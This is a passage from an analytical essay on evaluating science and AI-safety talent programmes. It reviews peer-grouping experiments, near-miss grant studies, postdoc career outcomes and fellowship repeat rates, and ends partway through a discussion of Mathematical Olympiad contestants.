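Meyerhoff is still running and has celebrated its 500th doctorate. The Baltimore Banner found that the Penn State and UNC programmes had also escaped federal scrutiny. Meyerhoff's leaders attribute its survival to admitting students of all races. Its funding probably helps too, since the money for scholarships comes from the original gift, other donations and the university, not from NIH.

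### Whether the group itself helps

Staff at these programmes think keeping students together is essential. Thomas Freeman, who directs the UNC programme, told The Hechinger Report that a cohort gets students through four years of difficult courses, but loses its cohesion if it grows too large. Penn State's director, Amy Freeman, thinks no part of the programme would work without the rest.

They may be right, but copying the whole package can't show which parts matter. Maton and colleagues looked for evidence in a survey of 109 Meyerhoff scholars. Those who felt a stronger sense of community after the summer bridge said a year later that the programme had been more useful to them, and a year after that were more likely to see themselves as scientists. But the students rated all of this themselves, and a student who is enthusiastic at the beginning may give high ratings throughout. Everyone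 in the survey also belonged to a cohort, so there was no comparison group without one.

Researchers have run better experiments on a narrower matter, which is how much it matters who the other people in a group are.

### Squadrons designed to help weak students

The US Air Force Academy puts its first-year students into squadrons. The 30 or so first-years in each squadron live in neighbouring rooms, eat and study together, and have little chance to mix with other squadrons that year. For a long time the academy assigned students to squadrons at random, so *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) could measure how much students affected each other's grades.

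They found that students in the bottom third by predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high SAT verbal scores. Increasing the share of high scorers from 28% to 38% raised a weak student's grade average by about 0.05 on a four-point scale. Students with middling predicted grades did not benefit.

The academy's leaders wanted fewer failing students, so they let the researchers try applying this result. For the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008, the academy assigned half the students to squadrons at random, as usual. A computer sorted the other half to give weak students as many high-scoring peers as possible. To make room, it moved many middling students into squadrons of their own. The table shows what the researchers expected and what happened, in grade points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

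| Students by predicted grades | Expected effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 (± 0.061) |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 (± 0.076) |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 (± 0.071) |

The weak students did worse than those in random squadrons. Their loss was small and of borderline statistical significance, but it is very unlikely that bad luck hid a real gain of the expected size. In the researchers' simulations, a true gain of that size produced a negative result only 39 times in 1,000.

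The likely explanation is that the students formed their own groups. The new squadrons had many strong students and many weak ones, but few in between. In a survey afterwards, weak students in these squadrons were much more likely than those in the control group to study with other weak students. The middling students may have gained because they no longer spent time with weak ones. The experiment did not randomise friendships, so this explanation is less certain than the effect on grades.

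The old data contained no sign of this. A few randomly assigned squadrons had happened to be similarly divided, and by most measures their weak students had done slightly better than average. But none was as sharply divided as the computer's squadrons, which put strong and weak students together without the people who might have connected them.

This is a reason to be careful about mixing extremes of experience in a cohort. Pivotal, for example, takes both undergraduates and experienced engineers. If a programme has only beginners and veterans, each group may mostly talk among themselves, and a few people with intermediate experience may help more than another expert. It would also be wise to try a new mix on part of one intake before relying on it.

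A programme gains overall from rearranging people only if some of them benefit more than others from the same peers. If a strong student helps every squadron equally, moving that student helps one squadron as much as it hurts another. Across all the students in the Air Force experiment, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

### Founders paired at random

*When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that used assigned pairs instead, so participants could not choose whom to work with. It took place in January 2016 at a three-day retreat in Mysore, India, for founders of growing technology companies. More than 500 founders applied and 173 attended. The researchers paired 100 of them at random, and for two days the partners advised each other on managing people and growing their companies. Aramburu's trial had offered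 some women bootcamp places in pairs to test whether having a partner helped. All 100 founders in the Mysore experiment had a partner, so it tested whether it mattered who the partner was.

Before the retreat, founders had reported how often they set goals with their teams, measured performance and gave employees feedback. Some did these things every week and others once a year. Two years later, founders whose partners had scored one standard deviation higher on how often they did these things, roughly the difference between monthly and weekly, had 28% more employees, and their companies were 10 percentage points more likely to have survived.

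Those two results overlap. Chatterji and colleagues measured size as the natural logarithm of the number of employees plus one, and counted closed companies as having no employees. A typical company with nine employees therefore falls by 2.3 (ln 10) if it closes. A 10-point difference in survival would lower the average by 0.23, equivalent to a 26% difference in size, even if the surviving companies were all equally large. The researchers report that surviving companies also grew more slowly if the founder's partner had been a passive manager, but most of the 28% could come from closures.

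The effect is surprisingly large for two days of conversation, and the sample is small. Founders were paired at random, so they did not choose their partners, but the researchers did not randomise the advice itself, and active managers tended to run larger companies and to have attended better business schools. Controlling for the partner's training, experience and company made little difference to the results, which suggests that the effect came from how the partner managed people. A year after the retreat, founders with active partners also reported making more changes to how they managed employees.

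Founders who had a business degree or had been through an accelerator or incubator responded little to their partners. They may have had less to learn, or been more sceptical of what they heard. Deliberately pairing untrained founders with trained ones who have good habits could therefore do more good than pairing founders at random, because an untrained founder can gain a lot from a strong partner and a trained founder with good habits loses little by having a weak one.

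Advice from peers can also do harm. Founders whose partners rarely managed anyone were more likely to fail, and they don't seem to have known to ignore the advice. A programme that encourages participants to learn from each other should therefore find out who is worth learning from, particularly when the others are new to the field. It could then assign particular people to work together. The Air Force students shared a squadron with strong peers but could still avoid them, whereas each founder in Mysore had to work with one other person for two days.

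## Research fellowships and grants, winners against near misses

Azoulay and colleagues had no information on HHMI's runners-up, so they looked elsewhere for a comparison group. Many public funders score every proposal, fund the best-ranked ones until the money runs out, and keep the scores. Researchers can therefore compare near misses with narrow winners and follow both groups for years through grant records and publications, without relying on surveys.

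### A Dutch grant for recent PhDs

The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) offers Veni grants of €250,000 to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate and Vidi grants of up to €800,000 to mid-career scientists. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested whether winning a Veni helps scientists win a Vidi later. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of early success to bring more success later, even among equally talented people.

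NWO's grants suit this test because NWO applies its cutoff strictly, so every winner scored higher than every rejected applicant. Bol and colleagues compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it. The third row of the table follows from the first two.

| Outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
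| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won one, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

If the Veni grant had no effect, gaps as large as the first two would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. The evidence on professorships is weaker but still significant at the 5% level. Away from the cutoff, applicants in neighbouring ranks had similar chances of winning a mid-career grant, as we would expect if the grant, not ability, caused the jump at the cutoff.

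Bol and colleagues also added up what applicants won in four later competitions, two Dutch and two European. Not counting the Veni grant itself, narrow winners had won about €40,000 more than near misses after four years and €180,000 more after eight, when their total was more than twice that of near misses. Their later grants were no larger than those of near misses, so the difference came from winning more often.

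Near misses fell behind partly because many of them stopped applying. If they had applied as often as the narrow winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. That would have closed 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate of 44%, they would have closed about 8 points. Lower participation therefore explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap. Bol and colleagues found that differences in how often people left academia or moved abroad did not explain it.

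The rest of the gap comes from narrow winners succeeding more often when they applied. They had not published more or attracted more citations than near misses, so reviewers were not simply rewarding better work. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, which would be a form of certification. It may also have given winners more time to write a good proposal.

### Postdoctoral fellowships at the NIH

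*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships (F32s) from 1980 to 2000. These fellowships support people with new doctorates while they do research under a senior scientist. Winning one led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. A regression discontinuity and an ordinary regression gave about the same estimate.

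The same two economists also studied the R01, NIH's main grant for scientists who run their own projects, and found that it increased publications by 1.2 over five years, or 7%, according to *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021). This percentage differs from the fellowship's because R01 applicants were already publishing much more. The figures imply about 17 papers in five years without an R01, compared with about five without a fellowship.

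Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, question whether the F32 has a real cutoff. After reviewers score the applications, staff at each NIH institute review the best ones again for fit with the institute's priorities. Between 1996 and 2008, about one decision in eight did not follow the order of the scores. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that a regression discontinuity is not valid here. That conclusion may be too strong, since the Start-Up Chile study dealt with much more official discretion by measuring how much the cutoff changed a startup's chance of taking part. But institutes that often chose applicants out of order may have had no clear cutoff to use.

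Heggeness and colleagues used matching instead. Their sample was 14,276 applicants with fairly good scores, of whom 9,276 won a fellowship. The table shows how many percentage points more likely fellows were to win an NIH research grant at least four years after applying. The 95% margins of error come from the published standard errors.

| Method | Any research project grant | R01 or equivalent |
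|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +10.1 | +8.2 |
| Matched on review score | +4.0 (± 1.8) | +2.6 (± 1.6) |
| Matched on score, institute, background and other records | +6.3 (± 2.0) | +4.6 (± 1.8) |
| Smaller, better balanced sample, matched on score | +1.5 (± 2.2) | +1.0 (± 2.0) |

Heggeness and colleagues emphasise the second and third rows, which suggest that selection explains between about 40% and 70% of the original gaps. The last row is less encouraging because it is compatible with no effect. Oddly, matching on more characteristics gives a larger estimate, possibly because pairs matched on many things at once are less alike on the review score, which matters most. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, gave higher ranges of 6.3 to 8.2 points for any research grant and 4.6 to 6.1 for an R01.

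The main doubt about all of these estimates is whether NIH staff could recognise promise that the records don't show. Heggeness and colleagues think this unlikely, because applicants within an institute were similar and staff saw little that the researchers could not account for. But staff read the whole application and the reviewers' comments, and they sometimes chose an applicant with a worse score whom they thought more likely to succeed. If those judgements were better than chance, matching overstates the effect of the fellowship.

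As in the Netherlands, much of the difference came from who applied again. Before matching, about 42% of fellows and 29% of the others later applied for an NIH research grant. Among those who applied, 63% of fellows and 57% of the others won at least one. If the others had applied as often as fellows and still succeeded 57% of the time, the pre-matching gap in later funding would have shrunk by about three-quarters.

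### Graduate fellows and honorable mentions

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship supports students at the start of their research training. It pays for three years of graduate study and was worth $138,000 in 2021. NSF also gives an "honorable mention" to strong applicants who don't receive a fellowship. The research organisation NORC used these applicants as a comparison group in its evaluation of the programme (NORC, 2015).

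Graddy-Reed and colleagues did the same with 3,678 fellows and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005, after matching them on their characteristics before the award. A fellowship raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance that a graduate's first job would be an academic research position by 4.3 points. It raised the chance of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points, but had no significant effect on the chance of getting a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent professorship. Fellows also published more, were cited more and had more co-authors.

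The researchers had wondered whether the fellowship might harm students by making them independent too soon. Most American science students support themselves as research or teaching assistants, and a research assistant learns by working on a professor's project. But fellows were more likely than honorable mentions to publish with their adviser, so the fellowship doesn't seem to have cut them off from their advisers.

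These effects are modest, and the comparison could understate or overstate them. It could understate them because people with honorable mentions could also list their award on their CVs, which gave them some of the benefit of certification. It could overstate them because reviewers had preferred the fellows, perhaps for reasons that the matching missed.

### More money but few extra papers

Early grants often have a clearer effect on later funding than on publications. In the latest evidence, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners and 406 losers from the last stage of competitions for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. The study weighted the two groups to make them alike in age, earlier publications, previous funding and other characteristics. Winners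 received much more research income afterwards, but the estimated effect on publications was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.14 standard deviations either way.

Losing a competition often doesn't stop the research. Unsuccessful F32 applicants may work on a mentor's grant, get money from a foundation or apply again, and most of these routes let them keep publishing. Stavropoulou and Viney note that each R01 in Jacob and Lefgren's study was worth about $1.7 million and produced only about one extra paper. Such a small difference would be hard to explain if the losers had stopped work.

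Competitions can also turn a small advantage into a large one. A funder that can support 25 of 100 proposals gives a full grant to the applicant ranked 25th and nothing to the one ranked 26th. An earlier award that moves someone up a few places can therefore decide who gets €800,000, but it doesn't help anyone write more papers.

Even the small effects on publications may not be entirely due to the grants. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* found no gain in publications or citations from Russian grants in medicine. Combining the Russian results with those from medical competitions in the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small gain, which the paper attributes to the way young scientists' careers develop. Suppose winners published four papers before a competition and eight after it, while losers went from two to four. Both groups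 doubled their output, so the grant may have had no effect, but subtracting the earlier figures would show that winners gained two more papers than losers.

Averages could also hide gains for some people. Stavropoulou and Viney found that women who won an award attracted more citations than similar women who did not, by 0.16 standard deviations (± 0.11), while the estimate for men was slightly negative. In interviews with award holders, women valued the protected time and the maternity policies, and 14 of the 24 women had taken maternity leave during the award. But the estimates for women and men differ by 0.21 (± about 0.24), so the difference could be due to chance. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite an earlier study of the NSF fellowship that found the opposite pattern, with men publishing more and no sign of an effect on women.

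### Near misses who stayed

Being turned down might even help some people, if it makes them improve their ideas or work harder. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, looked for this effect among junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, within three years of first applying to NIH. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, all with scores within five points of the funding line. The two groups were similar in all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier publications, citations and institutional reputation.

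Near misses were more likely than narrow winners to leave the NIH system for good, never again applying for or receiving one of its grants. The share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses after one year and 11.8 points lower after seven. By a regression discontinuity estimate, a near miss raised the chance of permanent departure by 12.6 points over ten years. Some may have continued in science with other funding, but many probably did not.

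Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed published about as many papers per person as the narrow winners who stayed, although they received an average of $290,000 less from NIH in the first five years. In those first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were "hits", meaning in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The gap was similar in the following five years.

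Chance could explain the gap more easily than the main comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000, but their test treats every paper as separate evidence. Papers by the same person tend to have similar success, so a few very good scientists can strongly affect the result. The regression discontinuity gives a larger estimate, with the chance that a paper is a hit rising by 6.1 percentage points, but this is only just significant at the 5% level.

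Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker scientists leaving after rejection can't explain the whole difference between near misses and narrow winners, and that the setback seems to have improved those who persevered. To test this, they removed narrow winners from the comparison until the same share of each group remained. They removed winners with many papers and few hits, which raised the winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near misses' odds of a hit were still about 17% higher.

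That conclusion depends on who left the winning group. Suppose there are 100 people on each side of the cutoff. In each group, half are strong scientists, for whom 20% of papers are hits, and half are ordinary scientists, for whom 10% are. All publish the same number of papers, and rejection doesn't change anyone's ability. If 80 winners stay, 40 strong and 40 ordinary, their hit rate is 15%. If 70 near misses stay, all 50 strong scientists and 20 ordinary ones, their rate is 17.1%. Removing ten ordinary winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' rate to only 15.7%, so near misses still look better even though rejection didn't improve their work.

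This could happen if strong winners felt free to move to another funder or a company, while strong near misses still needed a grant and were confident enough to try again. The real test was somewhat tougher than this example, because Wang and colleagues removed people based on how their papers had turned out, which also removed some who had just been unlucky. They also found that the near misses and winners who stayed had looked alike before the decision. Still, we can't infer much about which people leave from how many leave.

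The Dutch results are another reason for doubt. Bol and colleagues counted the publications and citations of everyone near the cutoff, including those who never applied for another grant, and found no advantage for near misses. This doesn't refute the American finding, because the grants, countries and fields differ. But across other funders, early winners' advantage in later funding has been more consistent than the benefit of a setback, and I don't expect rejection to improve most people's work.

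Even if the benefit is real, it may only make up for the people who leave. If 80 of 100 narrow winners stay and publish ten papers each, a hit rate of 13.3% gives about 106 hits. If 69 of 100 near misses stay and also publish ten papers each, a hit rate of 16.1% gives about 111. Science would gain almost nothing overall, and 11 more people would have left the NIH system.

### Beyond the cutoff

Results at a cutoff are weak evidence about the applicants a programme most wants. A top-ranked applicant may gain more than a borderline one because they can do more with the money, or less because they have other offers. Evidence on this is thin. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that the NSF fellowship had weaker effects on the most productive students, although it still increased their citations. In an earlier study of life scientists, they found that students who had not yet published accounted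 for most of the gain in publications. Neither finding comes from comparing top-ranked winners with equally strong applicants who lost.

When near misses find other funding, the gap in outcomes between them and the winners narrows, as it did in Aramburu's trial when controls joined other bootcamps. The gap is then a fair estimate of what one more fellowship adds when others are available, but it understates the value of having any fellowship at all.

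Excluding unsuccessful applicants who found other funding doesn't solve this. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 of them, about a tenth of the unsuccessful group, because they had won an early-career award from another funder. These applicants were probably among the strongest, so excluding them may weaken the comparison group and make the award look more effective than it was. Heggeness and colleagues kept such applicants but counted only NIH grants as later success, so a scientist who did well with foundation funding would count as a failure.

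Winners also likely displace other scientists. If NWO has a fixed budget for mid-career grants, most of the €180,000 gap may be money that another scientist would have received. Likewise, if universities create no more professorships, winners may fill posts that would have gone to others. Science gains only if the early grant makes people do better work or helps funders choose better scientists. Publications and citations showed no jump, so there is little reason to think that this grant improved winners' work.

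The gap between winners and near misses can also include harm to the losers. The Dutch figures show that 59% of narrow winners and 40% of near misses applied for a mid-career grant, but not how many would have applied if the Veni competition had never existed. If 40% would have, winning encouraged people and losing made no difference. But if 59% would have, the whole 19-point gap came from discouraging the losers, and a funder would be wrong to count it as a benefit of the grant.

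This matters more when a programme rejects many people for each one it accepts. MATS turned down about 17 applicants for every offer in its summer 2026 round. If rejection made each of them just one percentage point less likely to enter the field, the combined loss would offset a 17-point increase in one fellow's chances. The real loss could be much smaller, since many of those applicants may have been unlikely to enter the field anyway or may not have been discouraged. As a remedy, Bol and colleagues suggest telling near misses how close they came, which costs almost nothing.

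## Postdoctoral posts as bridges and as holding patterns

The F32 fellowships pay for postdocs, which are temporary research posts. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) quotes the official American definition of a postdoc, a "temporary and defined period of mentored, advanced training" that prepares someone for an independent career. A postdoc can be a bridge to a permanent job, but it can also be somewhere to wait when there are too few of those jobs. Safety fellowships are much shorter, but people could wait in the same way by taking one after another.

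American universities had 69,877 postdocs in 2024, the most on record, according to *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, a bulletin from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES). More than half worked in biology or clinical medicine, and 58% held temporary visas. Ginther and Rosenbloom suggested in 2025 that cuts to research funding and limits on immigration might mean the number had peaked. The 2024 count predates the cuts, so they may still be right.

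### How a training post became a queue

In the 1960s a postdoc was a fairly short route to a faculty job. By 1981, when the National Research Council published *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*, faculty jobs had become harder to get. Most postdocs (84%) had taken the post to gain research experience, work with a particular group or change fields, but 16% had taken it because they had found no other job. Almost 40% of people who had finished chemistry and physics doctorates in 1972 reported extending their postdocs for lack of other work.

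Between 1979 and 2019 the number of postdocs roughly quadrupled, while the number of graduate students only doubled. Biomedicine shows how this can happen. Over about five years from 1998, NIH doubled its research funding from $9.8 billion to $19.6 billion. Professors with new grants needed people to do the work, so they hired postdocs from abroad and took on more doctoral students. Those students finished five or six years later, after funding had stopped growing. American universities awarded about 8,500 life science doctorates in 2004 and 12,000 in 2012, but the number of faculty posts did not grow to match.

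Laboratories had little reason to want fewer postdocs waiting for faculty posts. In 2023, 62% of postdocs were paid from research grants, and only 14% had fellowships or traineeships. A professor hires postdocs because they are skilled and fairly cheap, and loses nothing if they can't find a permanent job later. Suppose 100 people a year start postdocs in the hope of a faculty post, but only 25 posts open. If the other 75 give up after three years, laboratories will have about 225 postdocs at any time who will never get a faculty post. If they give up after six years, laboratories will have about 450, but still only 25 people a year will get faculty posts.

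### How many get across

Kahn and Ginther (2017), in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine*, studied 10,402 people who earned biomedical doctorates in the United States between 1980 and 2010. About four in five started a postdoc within three years. These postdocs spent an average of 4.5 of their first eight years after the doctorate in postdoctoral posts. Ten years after the doctorate, 27% of former postdocs had tenured or tenure-track research jobs, and 35% worked in industry. Among the most recent group with ten years of data, who finished between 2001 and 2003, only 21% had tenured or tenure-track research jobs. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite another study, using similar data, which found that 17% of scientists eventually get from a postdoc to the tenure track.

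*Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024) gives a much more hopeful figure. It links publication records to online CVs for 45,572 people worldwide and finds that 41% left academia after a postdoc, which implies that 59% got faculty jobs. But the sample includes only people who went from a postdoc to either a faculty post or a job outside academia, so it excludes those who stayed at universities in other research jobs. It also covers every discipline, including those where faculty posts are easier to get than in biomedicine.

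People rarely take a postdoc expecting to leave academia. *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2023) cites work by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach in which biomedical PhDs said they took postdocs to get a tenure-track research job. Advisers' expectations also push them towards academic careers. A postdoc makes sense for anyone set on a faculty post, because fewer than 8% of the tenured and tenure-track researchers in Kahn and Ginther's sample had skipped it. But most people who take a postdoc to get a tenure-track research job don't get one.

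### What the wait costs

In the first four years after their doctorates, people who started in postdocs earned a median of $44,724 a year in 2013 dollars, while those who went straight into other work earned $73,662. Over 4.5 years, that difference comes to about $130,000. Ten years after the doctorate, former postdocs still earned $12,002 a year less than similar people who had not done a postdoc, and the difference remained statistically significant until year 13.

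Kahn and Ginther also added up earnings over the first 15 years, giving less weight to later years. In industry, former postdocs earned 21% less ($239,970) than people who had skipped the postdoc. The loss was 17% in government or non-profit jobs, and also in university research jobs off the tenure track ($128,297).

Part of the explanation is that ten years after the doctorate, a typical former postdoc has spent only about half that time in an ordinary job. Diethorn and Marschke add that former postdocs earn less when their later job doesn't use what they learned as postdocs. Three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. Using the same government surveys, Diethorn and Marschke estimate that former postdocs earn 12% less overall and 16% less in industry, but 16% more in university research jobs off the tenure track.

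It is harder to say how much of the loss the postdoc causes, because the people who skip it are an unusual minority. Kahn and Ginther found that postdocs tended to come from better departments and finish their doctorates faster. If postdocs are more able on average, the true loss could be larger than the estimate. Kahn and Ginther also considered whether people who skip the postdoc might be better at work outside academia, but rejected this because former postdocs would then earn more in university research jobs, and in their data former postdocs earned less.

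Diethorn and Marschke's results weaken that argument. Kahn and Ginther had grouped people by the job they held ten years after the doctorate, but many researchers move in and out of university jobs. When Diethorn and Marschke used the job each person held in each year, the loss in university research became a gain. We would expect a gain in universities and a loss in industry if postdocs teach skills that companies don't need, but also if people with a gift for basic research take postdocs and people with commercial skills go straight to companies.

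Diethorn and Marschke tested for hidden differences of this kind, and their results held up. Their test assumes, roughly, that the hidden differences resemble the measured ones. But the measured ones mostly reflect academic ability, and someone who skips a postdoc for a good company offer may have quite different strengths. Selection could therefore explain some of the later pay gap, but it is less likely to explain the low pay during the postdoc.

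These surveys also exclude people with foreign doctorates. NCSES's *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees* reports that 47% of postdocs whose universities gave their background had earned their doctorates abroad. For many of them, the alternative to an American postdoc is a job in another country, so the estimates are of little use for judging what they gain or lose.

### The case for the bridge

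Some postdocs do get the research jobs they wanted. Diethorn and Marschke estimate that a postdoc raises the chance of a tenure-track research job by 21 percentage points and, among people who end up in industry, raises the chance of a research job by 12 points.

Combining this with Kahn and Ginther's figures gives a very rough estimate of the cost. About 23 of every 100 former postdocs are in tenure-track research ten years after the doctorate. If each of the other 77 loses between $128,000 and $240,000, they lose $10 million to $18 million in total, or about $470,000 to $880,000 for each of the 21 additional tenure-track researchers. The estimate leaves out the value of postdocs' research, which is considerable but mostly benefits other people.

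A postdoc also gives people time to build a record of their own. Duan and colleagues found that postdocs were much more likely to stay in academia if they published a hit paper, again defined as one in the top 5% by citations. A hit during the postdoc mattered more than one during the doctorate. People who published less often after the doctorate than during it were more likely to leave.

This doesn't show that another good paper would keep the same person in academia. Someone who has decided to leave has less reason to finish papers, so the decision may cause the drop in output. People with longer postdocs also have more chances to produce a hit.

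A moderate change of topic may help postdocs who stay in academia. Duan and colleagues measured the citations of papers that new faculty members published two to four years after starting the job. Those who had changed topic moderately between the doctorate and the postdoc did better than those who had changed very little or a great deal. Those who had moved abroad also did slightly better, but moving to another university in the same country made almost no difference. Again, the people who moved may have been more ambitious or had better offers.

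Some postdoctoral awards include funding for the next step. NIH's K99/R00 supports a postdoc for up to two more years, then provides up to three years of research money if the holder gets a faculty job. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a 2019 study by Pickett that links NIH's career development awards, which include the K99/R00, to winning a first R01. This link is weak evidence that the awards help, because NIH gives them to people who already look likely to succeed. The money may also persuade a university to hire the holder instead of an equally good candidate without it.

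A cheaper idea is to plan the training properly. Geoff Davis's survey of American postdocs, *Doctors Without Orders* (2005), linked structured training and written plans to greater satisfaction and more papers. But organised postdocs with attentive supervisors are more likely to have a plan, so the plan itself may not be the cause. A university could easily test whether plans help by choosing at random which new postdocs write one with their supervisors.

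### A pay floor and a five-year limit

In December 2023, a working group advising NIH's director proposed raising the minimum postdoctoral stipend to $70,000. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology reported that the group also recommended that NIH stop supporting anyone as a postdoc after five years, even if they had moved between institutions.

NIH has raised starting pay about halfway to $70,000. The starting stipend for its fellows and trainees rose from $56,484 in 2023 to $61,008 in 2024, when NIH planned further increases over five years, according to BioNTX's *NIH to increase pay levels for pre- and postdoctoral scholars*. But later increases have been small. NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026) sets the starting stipend at $63,480, only $828 more than the year before. At that rate, it would take about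 another eight years to reach $70,000. Universities also don't have to match these stipends when they pay postdocs from research grants, although the working group encouraged them to treat the stipends as a minimum.

The five-year limit does not seem to have become policy. FASEB's *Washington Update* reported that NIH asked for comments in 2024 on the limit and on a possible restructuring of the K99/R00. AAMC, which represents American medical schools, opposed a fixed limit without clear exceptions. Members of ASM, the microbiologists' society, disagreed, and some thought a limit would make it easier to get a postdoc. NIH has long had a softer rule for its own laboratories, the *5 Year/8 Year Duration Rule*, which requires them to justify keeping a trainee for more than five years.

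A strict limit could shorten the queue without creating any more permanent jobs. It would help people who would otherwise wait for years and then leave, but it could end some careers that would have succeeded. In Kahn and Ginther's data, people who were in academic research ten years after the doctorate had spent an average of 5.1 years as postdocs, so many of them must have needed more than five years. The limit would directly affect only the postdocs whom NIH supports, roughly 28% of the total by NCSES's count.

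AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of NIH grants for research training and career development, which can help postdocs become independent researchers, fell in both 2025 and 2026. However, NIH gave R01s or similar grants to a record 1,648 early-stage scientists in 2026.

### How to recognise a holding pattern

People may be waiting instead of progressing if they repeat the same kind of post, take longer to reach a permanent job, or leave for work that uses none of the extra training. American biomedicine clearly has the first and last of these problems. Its postdocs often take several posts of two or three years each, and nearly half then leave research.

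The evidence on time is less clear. According to NIH (2026), the average age at which scientists first lead an R01 or similar project rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025. But Kahn and Ginther found no long-term increase in the average length of postdocs, even though the share of PhDs reaching the tenure track fell. Many universities had introduced time limits, which may have forced some people to leave, so the average length can stay the same even when postdocs' prospects get worse.

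In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked for safety fellows who had held more than one post. The study covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows at nine programmes, including ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, and IAPS, an American institute for AI policy.

| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
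| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |

Nearly a third of the Talos and IAPS fellows did another fellowship, either before or after. None of the 12 IAPS fellows did one afterwards. The share who did another fellowship afterwards was highest at ERA and Talos, at about 20%.

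The true rates are probably higher. Clay included current fellows, who have not had a chance to take another fellowship, and thinks people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. The data also have gaps, since Clay counts nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS but only four IAPS fellows with any other fellowship. The post's date is unclear, but the data are probably from after early 2024. MATS had only about 220 current and former fellows by then, and Clay found 218 and believed that many were missing.

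Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than 10% of fellows take another fellowship at a similar level. A commenter replies that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, while others need three. Many moves are also steps up, as MATS has its strongest links with SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, which often take people at an earlier stage. Pivotal offers its strongest projects up to six more months of funding, which gives people a next step without another application.

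A second fellowship can also help someone change subject, as a postdoc can. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes someone with a doctorate in AI alignment and earlier fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS who is now studying political legitimacy and the threat of authoritarianism. The biography doesn't show whether this person was moving into a useful new area or could not find a permanent job.

To tell a bridge from a holding pattern, an evaluator would need to know what fellows did next. Suppose that at each of two programmes, 11 of every 100 fellows take another fellowship. A year later, nine of the 11 from the first programme have permanent safety jobs, but only two of the 11 from the second do. The repeat rate is the same, but only the second programme looks like a holding pattern.

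Clay also estimates that about 80% of fellows still work in AI safety, but made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition. If the estimate counts people on another fellowship, retention would look better as more fellows took further fellowships while waiting for a job.

Repeat fellows also take places that newcomers could have had. There are an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year, though the count behind that estimate was still unpublished in the spring of 2026. If 11% of those fellows took another fellowship, they would fill 220 to 280 places, about as many as MATS offers in two cohorts.

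## Olympiads, talent searches and unused talent

Fellowships, grants and bootcamps choose from their applicants, so their records leave out people who could have done well but never applied. To find out how much talent goes unused this way, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on later success, such as scores from mathematics contests or school tests.

### The same score but fewer mathematicians

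The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants to attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations.

Contestants with higher scores went on to do more mathematics. The average score was 16 out of 42, and each extra point was associated with about a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. Gold medallists with mathematics doctorates were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from ten leading universities to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That multiple is based on very few people, because only about nine contestants (0.2%) won the medal.

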